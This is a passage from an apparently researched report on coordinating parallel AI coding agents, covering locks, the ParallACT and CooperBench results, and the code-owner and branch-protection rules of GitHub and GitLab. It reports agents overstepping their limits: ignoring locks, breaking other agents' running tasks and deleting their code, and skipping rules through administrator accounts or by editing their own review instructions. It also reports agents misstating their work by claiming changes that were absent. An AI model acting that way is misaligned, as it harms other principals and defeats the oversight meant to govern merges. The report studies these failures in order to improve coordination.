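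Sarkar also ran a separate test with heavier competition and counted cases of lock starvation, in which the system refuses an agent's requests for a lock several times in a row. There were none without coordination, 128 with leases alone and 12 with leases and the record. A starved agent keeps asking for the lock, but its principal may wait as long as if the agent had withdrawn. Granting locks in the order agents requested them would eventually give every agent a turn, if holders released their locks.

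In this second test, there were 192 conflicting edits with leases alone and 104 with no coordination, whereas in the first experiment leases had reduced such edits by two thirds. Sarkar's results therefore support combining leases with a record of finished work more clearly than they support using leases alone.

### Asking before writing

An agent that discovers a conflict when it tries to merge has already done the work. *ATM* (Huang, 2026) proposes checking for conflicts earlier, through "pre-write admission". Agents submit the changes they intend to make, and a program compares the parts of the code that each change would affect and depend on. The program then lets the changes go ahead together, combines them, puts them in order or refuses them. A separate component, which Huang calls a neutral steward, writes the approved changes to the shared files. Ordinary file locks remain as a fallback.

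This method could let two agents edit distant parts of one file at the same time, whereas a file lock would make one of them wait. Huang demonstrated it on 20 constructed scenarios and a few cases from real use, and claims only that it is feasible. It applies to agents that share a workspace. Git still handles pull requests from separate copies of a repository.

Claim Plane tests a similar idea with coding agents. Before an agent starts, a planning model declares which version of the code the agent will work from, what it will change and what it might change. If two declarations overlap in a way the system can't resolve, the agents work one after another. Nikolaev first tested this on six pairs of features, each pair from the same project. All six passed their tests, compared with two when the agents worked at the same time. But Claim Plane had made the agents take turns on every pair, and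 a simple rule that agents always take turns passed only four. The two methods amounted to the same thing here, so the difference shows that six pairs are too few to support firm conclusions.

A month later, Nikolaev's second paper, *Claim Plane* (2026), reported on 30 pairs with three runs each. The cautious version of the system reserved everything declared from the start. The flexible version reserved only the definite changes and let agents request the possible ones when needed.

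| Method | Runs in which both features worked | Runs in which agents took turns |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work at the same time | 21 of 90 (23.3%) | 0 |
| Claim Plane, cautious | 45 of 90 (50.0%) | 87 |
| Claim Plane, flexible | 20 of 90 (22.2%) | 36 |
| Agents always take turns | 45 of 90 (50.0%) | 90 |

The cautious version prevented interference. Among pairs the benchmark labelled as conflicting, it raised the success rate from 6.7% to 60.0%. Among the other pairs, the rate was 40.0% with or without it, so the system didn't make the agents better at programming. The size of the overall gain is uncertain because the 30 pairs came from only seven tasks. Nikolaev's 95% interval runs from about 10 to 60 percentage points.

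But the cautious version made agents take turns in 42 of the 45 runs where the benchmark expected no conflict. It succeeded exactly as often as the simple rule, and Nikolaev estimates that it took slightly longer, at 188 seconds per run compared with 181. Agents working at the same time took 134 seconds.

The flexible version let most of the non-conflicting pairs work at the same time, but it stopped 46 of the 90 runs because an agent tried to change code outside its declaration. In 45 of these, the declaration included the right file but the wrong part of it. The planner could predict which files an agent would change much better than which lines, even though Nikolaev had used the known solutions to direct the agents to relevant code. Broad claims therefore made agents wait unnecessarily, while narrow ones blocked work they needed to do. Nikolaev proposes letting agents amend a declaration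 partway through, but didn't test this.

### Locks in large projects

Carlini used a simple lock to coordinate 16 agents building a C compiler. To claim a task, an agent added a text file to a folder called `current_tasks` in the shared repository. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git's synchronization forced the second to choose another. Each agent worked on its own copy, merged in the others' changes and then deleted its lock file. Merge conflicts were frequent because the locks covered tasks, not source files, but the agents usually resolved them.

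This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to fix. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini doesn't say what they had locked at that point. Perhaps the agents reached the same bug from tasks with different names, which a lock on a named task can't prevent.

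Carlini solved the problem by dividing the work differently. A new test program compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler, so different agents encountered different bugs. The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines of code and could build a working version of Linux.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, had more trouble with locks. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026 that its agents first coordinated as equals by claiming tasks in a shared file, with a lock meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, tried to take it when they already had it, or changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents got only as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. According to Lin's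 longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, published in February, more prompting didn't help.

Cursor's lock protected the list of tasks, not the source code. A single lock that every agent needs is bound to become a bottleneck, so Cursor's experience doesn't show that separate locks on separate source files would be equally slow. It is more worrying that agents forgot and ignored locks, because they could do the same with any advisory lock.

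Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control, in which agents read freely but a write fails if the data have changed since the agent last read them. This was more reliable, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. In the February account, Lin links this caution to the agents' avoidance of conflict with one another. It continued after Cursor removed the locks, so the locks can't have been the only cause. Lin blames a lack of structure that left no agent responsible for the hard parts. Cursor replaced the group of equals with planners that create tasks and workers that carry them out, and hundreds of workers could then share a branch with few conflicts.

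In January, Lin wrote that workers could resolve conflicts themselves, but Lin's later post, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, says that workers are bad at this and "either overwrite the other change or abandon their own". Cursor now gives merge conflicts to a third agent that has no stake in either change. In a test with the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours, while the new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. Cursor had also changed its version control, planning and handling of large files, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the neutral agent.

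### What locks miss

Agents that lock separate files can still break each other's code, as Harry and Sally did. Suppose agent A reads `payments.py` to learn how a function works and then locks `orders.py` to write code that calls it. Meanwhile, agent B locks `payments.py` and changes the function.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) addresses this with STORM, a system that records the version of every file an agent reads. If any of those files has changed before the agent writes, STORM rejects the write and lists the changed files. In the example, A would have to look at the new function before saving its code. STORM can't help if A never read `payments.py`, and it may reject a write because of a change that doesn't matter. It also uses a brief reservation, a kind of lock, to stop two agents from endlessly invalidating each other's work.

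On a set of programming projects, agents using STORM passed more tests than agents in separate worktrees. With Sonnet 4.6, they passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests, compared with 63.8% for agents in worktrees. STORM also beat worktrees with the other two models, but with those models a single agent scored higher than either arrangement. In all the STORM runs, a manager first gave each agent its own files, so the results don't show how well the method would work among agents with separate principals.

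Advisory locks also don't stop an agent that never tries to acquire them, or one that terminates the process holding the lock. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks that required something a running task was already using, such as a lock, disk space or a network port. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and left the other one broken. Telling agents not to affect existing tasks made this less common but didn't stop it. The 44.5% figure covers many kinds of resource, so it doesn't measure how often agents break locks in particular.

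Even a lock that an agent can't avoid may fail to protect a running task if it doesn't record which task is using the resource. Zhu and colleagues tested a lock like this, which handled requests for each resource one at a time. Two very small models broke the running task in 83% and 92% of 60 invented conflicts, the same rates as without the lock. When LeaseGuard also recorded the owner and refused harmful actions by others, no running task broke. But LeaseGuard can only check actions that pass through it, so an agent with direct control of the machine could bypass it.

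Finally, a lock gives an agent working on a cancelled request the same protection as one making an urgent repair. LeaseGuard addresses this with a one-time permission to displace a particular task, but someone has to decide when to grant it.

A lock also doesn't prevent one agent from undoing another's work later. Suppose agent A's principal wants a timeout of 60 and agent B's wants 10. A takes the lock, writes 60 and releases the lock. B then takes it, reads the 60 and replaces it with 10. Both agents have used the lock correctly, but A's principal has still lost the change.

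## Do agents reconcile colliding requests if they take turns or talk?

When two requests collide, an agent can write code that satisfies both instead of replacing the other agent's change. Mediratta and colleagues tested how often agents do this when they take turns, exchange messages or don't know about each other. Their test set, ParallACT, released in November 2026, has 155 tasks for two agents, 85 with colliding requests and 70 with complementary ones. Agents did fairly well when they took turns and badly when they worked at the same time, and messages helped only a little.

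### The tasks

Each task starts from one of 11 open-source projects. Request A comes from SWE-Bench Pro, an older collection of programming problems. Request B is new, and another developer could plausibly have made it without knowing about A. The researchers wrote 27 of the tasks. GPT 5.6 Sol drafted the other 128, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

The two sorting requests from the start of this report are an example of a colliding task. Suppose a Python program sorts a list containing bob, Carol and alice. Carol comes first because Python puts capital letters before lowercase ones. A's principal wants the program to ignore capitalization, and B's principal wants descending order.

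| Version | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `names = sorted(names)` | Carol, alice, bob |
| A's | `names = sorted(names, key=str.lower)` | alice, bob, Carol |
| B's | `names = sorted(names, reverse=True)` | bob, alice, Carol |
| A's line, then B's line | both of the above | bob, alice, Carol |
| One line for both requests | `names = sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=True)` | Carol, bob, alice |

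Git reports a textual conflict here because both agents changed the same line. Keeping both lines doesn't help, since B's line sorts the list again and undoes A's. Someone has to write the line at the bottom of the table, which neither agent would write from its own request alone.

Mediratta and colleagues ran five checks to make sure that every colliding task has this structure:

1. The original program fails the tests for both requests.
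2. A reference solution for each request passes that request's own tests.
3. Applying the two reference solutions one after the other fails the combined tests.
4. Merging them in Git also fails the combined tests.
5. A solution designed for both requests passes the combined tests.

For complementary tasks, they checked that neither reference solution passes a joint test alone and that the two together do.

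The fifth check ensures that each of these "contradictory" tasks has a solution, so an agent that fails has missed it. The results therefore don't show how agents behave when their goals are incompatible. They also don't show how often requests collide in practice, because the researchers picked tasks in which they do.

As a baseline, the researchers gave both requests to a single agent to test whether a model can write the code when it has all the information. Collecting every request first would be impractical in a large project.

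### Working at the same time

In the parallel runs, each agent worked on its own copy of the code, and the researchers combined the two sets of changes afterwards. They tried applying both in turn, merging them in Git, and having a small language model resolve any conflicts. A run counted as a success if any of these methods produced a program that met both requests.

They tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 colliding and 35 complementary tasks. They also tested GLM 5.3 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash Next and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which are all open-weight models, on the full set of 155 tasks, running each model in two coding programs, Claude Code and Codex. The open-weight figures below are averages over these six model-program combinations.

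| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, colliding | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, colliding | Open-weight, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| A finishes, then B continues from A's code | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Both at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Both at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
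| Both at once, free messages through a shared file | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Both at once, synchronised messages through a shared file | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
| Both at once, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

The open-weight models failed in much the same way as Opus 4.8. In all six combinations, two unaware agents did much worse on colliding tasks than one agent with both requests. They also did worse on complementary tasks every time, though in two combinations the gap was small enough to be chance. As single agents, the open-weight models averaged 72% on the 50 colliding tasks that every model attempted, ahead of Opus 4.8, so their failures in pairs weren't simply due to weaker programming.

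The agents mostly wrote good code for their own requests. In the unaware runs with Opus 4.8, A's change passed its own tests in 68% of colliding tasks, B's passed in 92%, and at least one of them passed in 98%. Both changes therefore passed separately in 62% of tasks (68 + 92 − 98), the same as the single agent's success rate, but the combined program met both requests in only 16%. When each agent could run the tests for its own request, nearly all the separate changes passed, but joint success still reached only 38%. A single agent with the tests for both requests reached 98%.

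One task comes from Ansible, a tool for managing computers, and concerns a function that checks whether a name is valid. Request A is to make it reject non-English letters and reserved words such as `True`. Request B is to add an option to accept names with dots, such as `foo.bar`. A's agent rewrote the body of the function, while B's agent added the option to the old body. Each change passed its own tests, but Git reported a conflict, and none of the ways of combining them worked. When B's agent instead started from A's finished code, it added the option to the rewritten function and both requests succeeded.

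Complementary tasks usually failed in a different way. In 53% of these failures, the changes merged cleanly but the agents had chosen different names, inputs or forms of data. In one task, A's agent had to identify a type of network switch, and B's agent had to choose software labels based on that type. B's agent didn't know that anyone else was identifying the switch, so it wrote its own version of that step, which clashed with A's. Telling the agents about each other was enough to prevent this clash.

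The parallel results are probably worse than a real team would get. With ordinary pull requests, an agent whose change conflicts can update its branch and repair the code, but in ParallACT the agents couldn't do this after the merge. The model that resolved conflicts also had only about half a billion parameters. Using it instead of a Git merge raised the success of unaware agents on colliding tasks from 14% to 16% for Opus 4.8, and from 9% to 19% for the open-weight models. Mediratta and colleagues conclude that reconciling changes afterwards recovers little of the loss, but a capable coding agent might recover much more.

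### Taking turns

A hand-off works like a lock on the whole repository. B starts only after A has finished and works from A's code, so it can't erase A's changes by saving an outdated copy. B learns from the prompt that another agent has worked in the repository, but it has to infer from the code what that agent's principal asked for.

This raised Opus 4.8's success on colliding tasks from 16% to 54%. For the open-weight models, a hand-off did as well on average as a single agent with both requests. It also used about as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as two unaware agents.

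When agents take turns, the wait grows with the number of agents. If 100 agents each need half an hour, the last one waits 49.5 hours before it can start, mostly for agents whose work is unrelated to its own. Locks on single files shorten the queue, but they require agents to know in advance which files they will need.

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a schedule instead. Before any agent starts, a planner checks which parts of the code each task will touch. Agents run at the same time only if their parts don't overlap, and a change to an interface merges before the code that uses it. This could spare unrelated agents the wait, but the two sorting agents still couldn't work in parallel because both need the same line. The schedule also again requires someone to collect everybody's plans.

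Extra turns brought no clear benefit. When A and B each had two turns, Opus 4.8 succeeded on 50% of colliding tasks and 80% of complementary ones, about the same as with a single hand-off. On colliding tasks, two turns each used 1.88 times as many tokens as the single agent, while a single hand-off used 1.18 times as many.

### Overwriting after a hand-off

Taking turns prevents accidental overwriting, but an agent can still deliberately remove the previous agent's code. Mediratta and colleagues counted a hand-off as an overwrite if the receiving agent deleted at least half of the lines the previous agent had just added. Opus 4.8 did this in 23% of hand-offs on colliding tasks and 5% on complementary ones.

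The first agent's request succeeded in 37% of the runs with an overwrite and 73% of those without, while the second agent's success rate hardly changed. Deleting a line doesn't always break the first agent's work, because an agent can rewrite a function and keep what it does.

The researchers expected agents to treat each other's work more carefully if they could see who had written it, so they gave some agents access to the Git history. Overwriting instead rose from 15% of hand-offs to 30%. In the transcripts, agents that saw another agent's edits often compared them with their own request and concluded that the edits were a failed attempt at it. Without the history, agents sometimes took the same code for part of the existing program and built on it.

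The history also made it easier for agents to bring back their own work. When each agent had two turns, 15% of runs without history and 39% of runs with it had an agent restore at least three lines that the other had removed. In nearly a third of the cases with history, the agent used Git's commands for restoring old versions.

A history shows what changed and who changed it, but it may not show what the other principal wanted. ParallACT does not test a hand-off in which the second agent also reads the first agent's request. The agents seem to have removed code because they misunderstood its purpose, so this arrangement would be worth testing.

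Going last could be an advantage even without the history. The open-weight models succeeded on 60% of colliding tasks when A went first, but only 46% when B did. Most of the difference came from request B, whose tests passed in roughly 77% of runs when its agent went second and 55% when it went first. A's tests passed about equally often either way. The Ansible task suggests a possible reason. An agent that rewrites a function may drop an option that another agent has just added, whereas it is easy to add the option after the rewrite. The order of turns can therefore decide whose principal gets what they asked for.

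### Why messages helped so little

In the messaging runs, each agent had commands to send messages and read new ones. Some agents could use these as they liked, while the prompt told others to synchronise by exchanging plans before starting, checking in after each significant change and confirming their assumptions at the end. With synchronised messages, Opus 4.8 reached 22% on colliding tasks through a shared file and 32% with a separate inbox for each agent. The difference could be chance, and the open-weight models did no better with inboxes. Messaging with inboxes still fell far short of the 54% Opus 4.8 reached with a hand-off, and it used nearly twice as many tokens.

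Part of the problem was that agents often read messages too late or not at all. Most agents sent their first message before editing anything, but recipients read only 21% to 23% of all messages before they began to edit, because they checked for messages mainly at the start and end of their work. About a third of messages were never read, and more than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished.

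In 88% of conversations on colliding tasks, the agents discussed the code they both needed, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement. Yet 61% of the runs with an agreement ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of those succeeded. Claude Sonnet 5 classified the conversations for the researchers, and its labels matched a human's in 90% of a sample of 30.

Agents can agree on a design and still produce a merge conflict, because Git compares text. Suppose the sorting agents agree that one line should ignore capitalization and sort in descending order. A writes `sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=True)` and B writes `sorted(names, reverse=True, key=str.lower)`. The two lines do the same thing, but Git reports a conflict. In the transcripts, agents with a correct joint design failed over variable names, quotation marks and the order of imports. They also needed to agree on who would write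 the line.

Some agreements failed because nobody carried them out. In some runs, each agent left the merging to the other. In others, agents avoided the disputed code, which, like overwriting, can leave a request unmet.

### Knowing the other agent's request

In one arrangement, each agent also received the other's request word for word. Joint success on colliding tasks rose to 56%, about the same as for a hand-off, but this arrangement used more than twice as many tokens. The new prompt also told the agents that their changes would be merged and that both requests had to work afterwards, and it gave them a command that waits up to 90 seconds for a reply. These additions may have contributed as much to the improvement as reading the other's request did.

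The agents used what they knew to divide the work. They reached a concrete agreement in all 48 conversations on colliding tasks, and in 85% of them they assigned the disputed code to one agent. Merge conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth.

Runs that assigned an owner in this way succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. But if 85% of 48 conversations assigned an owner, only about seven did not, so the 29% would be two successes in seven runs, and the difference could easily be chance. The fall in merge conflicts is better evidence that having one agent edit the disputed code helps.

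In 15% of the conversations, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew. This is less harmful than leaving a request unmet, because both principals get what they wanted if the remaining agent does the work well. However, the principal whose agent withdrew now depends on an agent that takes instructions from somebody else. Mediratta and colleagues add that the approach can't scale, because one agent can't do the work of a whole company.

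### Agents that know they are teammates

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) had already tested agents that, unlike the unaware agents in ParallACT, know they are teammates and can send messages from the start. Each of its 652 tasks gives two agents different features to add to the same program. The researchers wrote the features to overlap and checked that a single program could contain all the features written for the same starting code.

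Agents running GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. Exchanging messages reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs when an agent's first message contained a plan and in 51.5% when it didn't. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents often agreed on which lines each would edit without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents successfully divided up the lines but never discussed which values their code should use.

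This also suggests that ParallACT's unread messages were only part of the problem. The CooperBench software put each message into the recipient's next prompt, so agents couldn't forget to check for it, but they still failed.

Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed runs. In 42%, an agent had heard the other's plan but worked as if the other's code wouldn't exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, for example by reporting a change that was missing from the merged program. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an exchange in which one agent warned its partner that adding code for both of them would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part, and did so.

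On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Success should fall somewhat if every agent adds a feature and all the features have to work. If each feature worked independently with probability q, then q² = 0.686 gives q ≈ 0.83, and success would fall to q³ ≈ 57% with three agents and q⁴ ≈ 47% with four. The actual figures are well below these, so the extra agents probably made coordination harder.

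Khatua and colleagues report in the October conference version of the paper that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three, so splitting the work can't be the whole reason that agents fail.

### What newer models changed

Later experiments with the CooperBench tasks have produced mixed results. In May, the project's website reported results for GPT-5.5 (CooperBench, 2026). In September, *Relic* included a comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 tasks (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

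| Model | One agent with both features | Two equal agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 50% | about 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 47 tasks | 55% | 28% |

With GPT-5.5, the gap between two equal agents and a single agent almost disappeared. The model may not be the only reason, because its agents also shared a Git repository and could fetch each other's code, whereas agents in the January experiment could only send messages. With Opus 4.6, pairs still succeeded only half as often as a single agent. This result and those for Opus 4.8 on ParallACT suggest that newer models don't reliably solve the problem.

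Sharing Git also produced a new pattern in 32% of the GPT-5.5 pairs, where both agents submitted identical changes. The project attributes this to agents fetching each other's code and ending up with only one of the two features. That can't be true of most successful pairs. Many successes must have come from pairs with identical or conflicting changes, because 51% of all pairs succeeded but only 13% submitted different changes that merged cleanly. Some agents presumably reconciled the requests well by putting both features into one version.

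The agents' messages show a clearer improvement. Khatua and colleagues had found them vague, inaccurate and badly timed, but in ParallACT, Opus 4.8 usually discussed the right code and often reached a specific agreement. Messages still arrived too late to be useful, and agents failed to turn their agreements into code that merged.

Some of the CooperBench tasks were also faulty. Du and colleagues excluded 183 of the 652 pairs, mostly because the tests required something that the written requests didn't mention or left open. They did this while evaluating their own system, whose score rose considerably as a result, but the ranking of the other arrangements didn't change. On the remaining tasks, one GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 66.3% of the time and two equal agents 59.1%. In at least one excluded pair, the written requests couldn't both be met, even though the researchers who wrote them had meant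 them to be compatible. One required a copy of a read-only file to stay read-only, while the other required the same operation to make it writable by default.

Teams with a leader did better than a single agent. In the GPT-5.5 experiment, a lead and a member shared a task list and notes. After the member finished its feature, the lead combined it with its own and reran the tests. These teams succeeded on 61% to 62% of all tasks. The lead typically worked for about two minutes after the member had finished, so the gain required some waiting. In a smaller test of about 50 tasks, removing the shared notes cut successes from 31 to 15.

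Equal agents can also do well with more structure. Du and colleagues built a system in which agents propose working rules and software enforces the ones they adopt. With Opus 4.6, it succeeded on 28 of the 47 tasks, compared with 13 for ordinary pairs and 26 for a single agent. It also made the agents review each other's work and submit one joint version, so the rules may not explain the whole improvement. In both systems, agents integrate the code and test the result instead of merging two finished changes. However, the agents in both shared a goal. A lead who answers to only one of two principals could use the integration step to favour that principal's request.

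## Do code owners and protected branches keep agents out of each other's code?

Code owners and protected branches control what gets merged into the main version, but they don't stop agents from editing each other's code. A named person can block a merge that would replace one agent's work with another's. How well this works depends on whose approval counts and which accounts can skip the rules, and coding agents complicate both.

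### Who must approve a change

On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS lists path patterns, each followed by one or more owners. Suppose a project has this one:

```
*                @ana
/src/            @ben
/src/payments/   @carla @dmitri
/.github/        @erin
```

The asterisk matches every file, and a path that ends in a slash matches everything in that folder. If several patterns match a file, only the last one counts, according to GitHub. Suppose the repository requires owners' approval, and an agent opens a pull request that changes three files.

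| Changed file | Matching lines | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| `README.md` | 1 | Ana |
| `src/orders.py` | 1 and 2 | Ben |
| `src/payments/refund.py` | 1, 2 and 3 | Carla or Dmitri |

The pull request needs three approvals, one for each file. Ben's approval doesn't count for `refund.py`, even though the file is in his folder, because line 3 overrides line 2. Either Carla or Dmitri can approve that file without the other. Later lines override earlier ones, so moving the first line to the bottom would make Ana the owner of the whole project.

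The last line covers the CODEOWNERS file itself, which this project keeps in the `.github` folder. GitHub recommends giving that file an owner, since anyone who can change it freely can remove the other owners. An agent can't choose its own reviewers by editing the file in its pull request, because GitHub uses the version on the base branch.

To require approval from more than one owner, a GitHub administrator needs a separate rule, introduced in *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025). It sets how many members of a given team must approve changes to chosen files. On GitLab, another code-hosting site, the owners file itself can require several approvals. Its *Syntax of CODEOWNERS file* explains that the file can have named sections, and that the last matching line in each section applies. If the first three lines above were in separate sections, `refund.py` would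 need approval from Ana, from Ben, and from either Carla or Dmitri.

An outdated list of code owners can leave code unprotected. If Carla and Dmitri both leave the company, GitHub no longer assigns them as owners. GitLab automatically approves a rule that has no valid owner, according to its *Advanced CODEOWNERS configuration*.

Even an up-to-date list controls only who approves a merge. Two agents can each spend hours rewriting `refund.py` on their own branches, and neither Carla nor Dmitri will get a review request until one of the agents opens a pull request and marks it as ready. By then, the agents may have duplicated each other's work or made conflicting changes.

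GitHub offers a stricter rule for private repositories. Administrators can reject any push that changes chosen paths, except from accounts they exempt, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*. An agent without an exemption could still edit its own copy of `refund.py`, but it couldn't push the change.

### What branch protection adds

Owner approval is one of several conditions a protected branch can impose. The table shows three others, based on GitHub's *About protected branches*.

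| Rule | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Required reviews | Merging without a set number of approvals from reviewers with write access | The author can add commits after the approval, unless another setting prevents this |
| Required tests | Merging while a required test is failing | Any account with write access can report that a test passed, unless the rule names the app that must report it |
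| No force pushes | Replacing the branch's history, which can discard other people's commits | The rule covers only the branches that the administrator has chosen |

Protecting a branch automatically bans force pushes, but an administrator has to turn on the other two protections. The ban often covers only the main branch. When 18 of Anthropic's agents picked the same branch name, protecting the main branch wouldn't have stopped one of them from force-pushing its version over another's.

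An approval becomes stale when the changes that would merge are no longer the ones the reviewer approved. Suppose Ben approves an agent's pull request that raises a timeout from 30 to 60, and the agent then adds a commit that changes the number of retries. By default, GitHub still counts Ben's approval, but an administrator can have it cancel approvals whenever the proposed changes differ from what the reviewer saw.

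This safer setting can slow agents down even when they have made no new changes. If another agent merges a related change, the first agent's pull request may no longer match the version Ben approved, and he has to approve it again. In a busy repository, this could happen repeatedly. A milder setting keeps earlier approvals but requires someone other than whoever pushed the latest version to approve it.

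A reviewer can also block a merge by requesting changes, but if that reviewer isn't available, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection. An agent with write access might therefore be able to dismiss an objection to its own work. Administrators can limit who may dismiss reviews, and GitHub has extended this option to rulesets, its newer system for protecting branches (*Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets*, 2026).

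The biggest gap is that some accounts can skip the rules. GitHub's branch protection rules don't apply to administrators by default, though a setting can change that. Rulesets let administrators exempt particular roles, teams and apps. Gaughan points out in *Remove misleading step from "Allow force push" instructions* that on GitLab, requiring owners' approval doesn't stop accounts that are allowed to push directly to the branch. An agent that uses an administrator's account gets the administrator's exemptions, so it can choose whether to follow the rules.

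### Which account does the agent use?

These rules distinguish between accounts, and several agents may share an account. If Ben runs three agents with his own login, CODEOWNERS can't assign a file to one of them and require the other two to ask for its approval.

Because Ben's agents share his account and GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, the agents can't approve each other's. But they can approve somebody else's. If Ana's agent changes `src/orders.py` and one of Ben's agents approves it from his account, GitHub records the owner's approval even though Ben never saw the change.

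GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, has a separate identity. GitHub says it can't merge pull requests or push to the main branch, and is subject to the same rulesets as human developers. Administrators can exempt it from rulesets. GitHub introduced this option in *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025), partly because Copilot couldn't sign its commits, and some repositories require signatures as proof of who made a change. Copilot can now sign its commits, so administrators who exempted it for that reason should probably remove the exemption.

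GitLab ties each agent to the person who started it. According to GitLab's *Composite identity*, the agent acts through a service account, an account for software that no person logs in to. The agent can access only what both the person and the service account can access. It also gets the person's role or the Developer role, whichever is lower, so its role is never higher than Developer even if the person's is.

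This protection doesn't cover GitLab's chat agent, or scheduled agents, which have no human user behind them. GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies* also describes a way to let chosen service accounts skip approval policies.

### Whose approval counts?

When a person asks an agent for a change, neither GitHub nor GitLab treats that person's approval as an independent check by default. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, their approval of Copilot's pull request doesn't count towards the required number. GitLab records the person as the author, and authors can't approve their own changes by default. GitLab reasons that, for compliance purposes, prompting an AI system to write code is equivalent to writing it yourself.

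This reasoning doesn't cover agents that start on their own. GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a guide for its developers, says that in this case GitLab records the service account as both author and committer. A person who schedules such an agent may therefore be able to approve the result.

The platforms differ on whether an agent's approval counts.

| Question | GitHub | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Does approval by the person who assigned the agent count? | No, for Copilot's pull requests | No, by default, if a person started the agent |
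| Does approval by the platform's own reviewing agent count? | Only if administrators turn this on | No |
| Can administrators exempt agents from some rules? | Yes | Yes |

Until September 2026, Copilot could comment on a pull request on GitHub but couldn't give an approval that counted. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced an option to make its approvals count, which is off by default and still in preview. Administrators can limit the option to certain file paths, and new commits cancel Copilot's approval.

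A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. The September announcement mentions no exception for these pull requests. If there is none, Ben could ask Copilot for a change, and Copilot's approval would count even though his own doesn't. Copies of one model often make similar choices, so a reviewer built on the same model as the coding agent may miss the agent's mistakes. Requiring approval from a human code owner would still put a person in charge of the merge.

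An agent's pull request can change the instructions for its own Copilot review, a weakness that CODEOWNERS avoids. GitHub explains that Copilot reads a repository's review instructions from the branch under review so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. GitHub recommends giving these instruction files a code owner and requiring that owner's approval. It also advises adding a human review, because Copilot can miss problems.

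GitLab's reviewing agent, Duo, approves a change when it finds nothing to comment on, but GitLab's *Code Review Flow* says this doesn't count towards the required approvals. GitLab's *Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits* reports a request from a customer that requires one approval for people's changes and wants two human approvals for agents' changes. GitLab had no built-in way to do this when the request was filed.

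### Strong, weak and collective ownership

*Code Ownership* (2006), by the software developer Martin Fowler, distinguishes three kinds of ownership. Under strong ownership, only the owner may change a piece of code, so everyone else has to ask the owner to make changes. Under weak ownership, anyone may change it, but the owner watches over it and others are expected to discuss large changes first. Under collective ownership, the whole team owns the code and any member can change any of it.

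Fowler dislikes strong ownership because people often need changes in code they don't own, and waiting for the owner slows them down. Some developers avoid the wait by copying the code into their own part of the program. An agent could do the same, and the project would then have two versions to maintain.

CODEOWNERS without required approval supports weak ownership, because the owner gets a review request but can't block the merge. Requiring the owner's approval moves it closer to strong ownership, though others can still write the change. GitHub's option to block pushes to chosen paths comes closest to strong ownership. Agents sometimes create strong ownership without any of these tools, as when pairs in ParallACT assigned the disputed code to one agent.

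The best-known evidence for clear ownership comes from *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), a study of Windows Vista and Windows 7 by Christian Bird, Nachiappan Nagappan and colleagues. They counted a developer as a minor contributor to a component if that person had made less than 5% of its changes. Components with more minor contributors had more failures, even after the researchers allowed for size, complexity and how much the code had changed. They recommended that experienced developers look more carefully at changes by minor contributors.

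The study doesn't prove that the minor contributors caused the failures, since a troublesome component may attract more people to fix it. The pattern was also much weaker outside Microsoft, in the seven open-source Java projects that Matthieu Foucault and colleagues studied in *On the usefulness of ownership metrics in open-source software projects* (2015). Fewer than half of the projects showed a significant relationship between ownership and faults, and component size mattered much more.

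No comparable study of agent-written code seems to exist, and the 5% measure would be hard to apply. Suppose 100 separate agent runs use the same account and each make one change to a component. Counting by account gives the component a single major contributor, which looks like very clear ownership, while counting by run gives it 100 minor contributors, each with 1% of the changes. Counting by run may be more accurate if the agents don't remember each other's work.

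### Separate files, shared bugs

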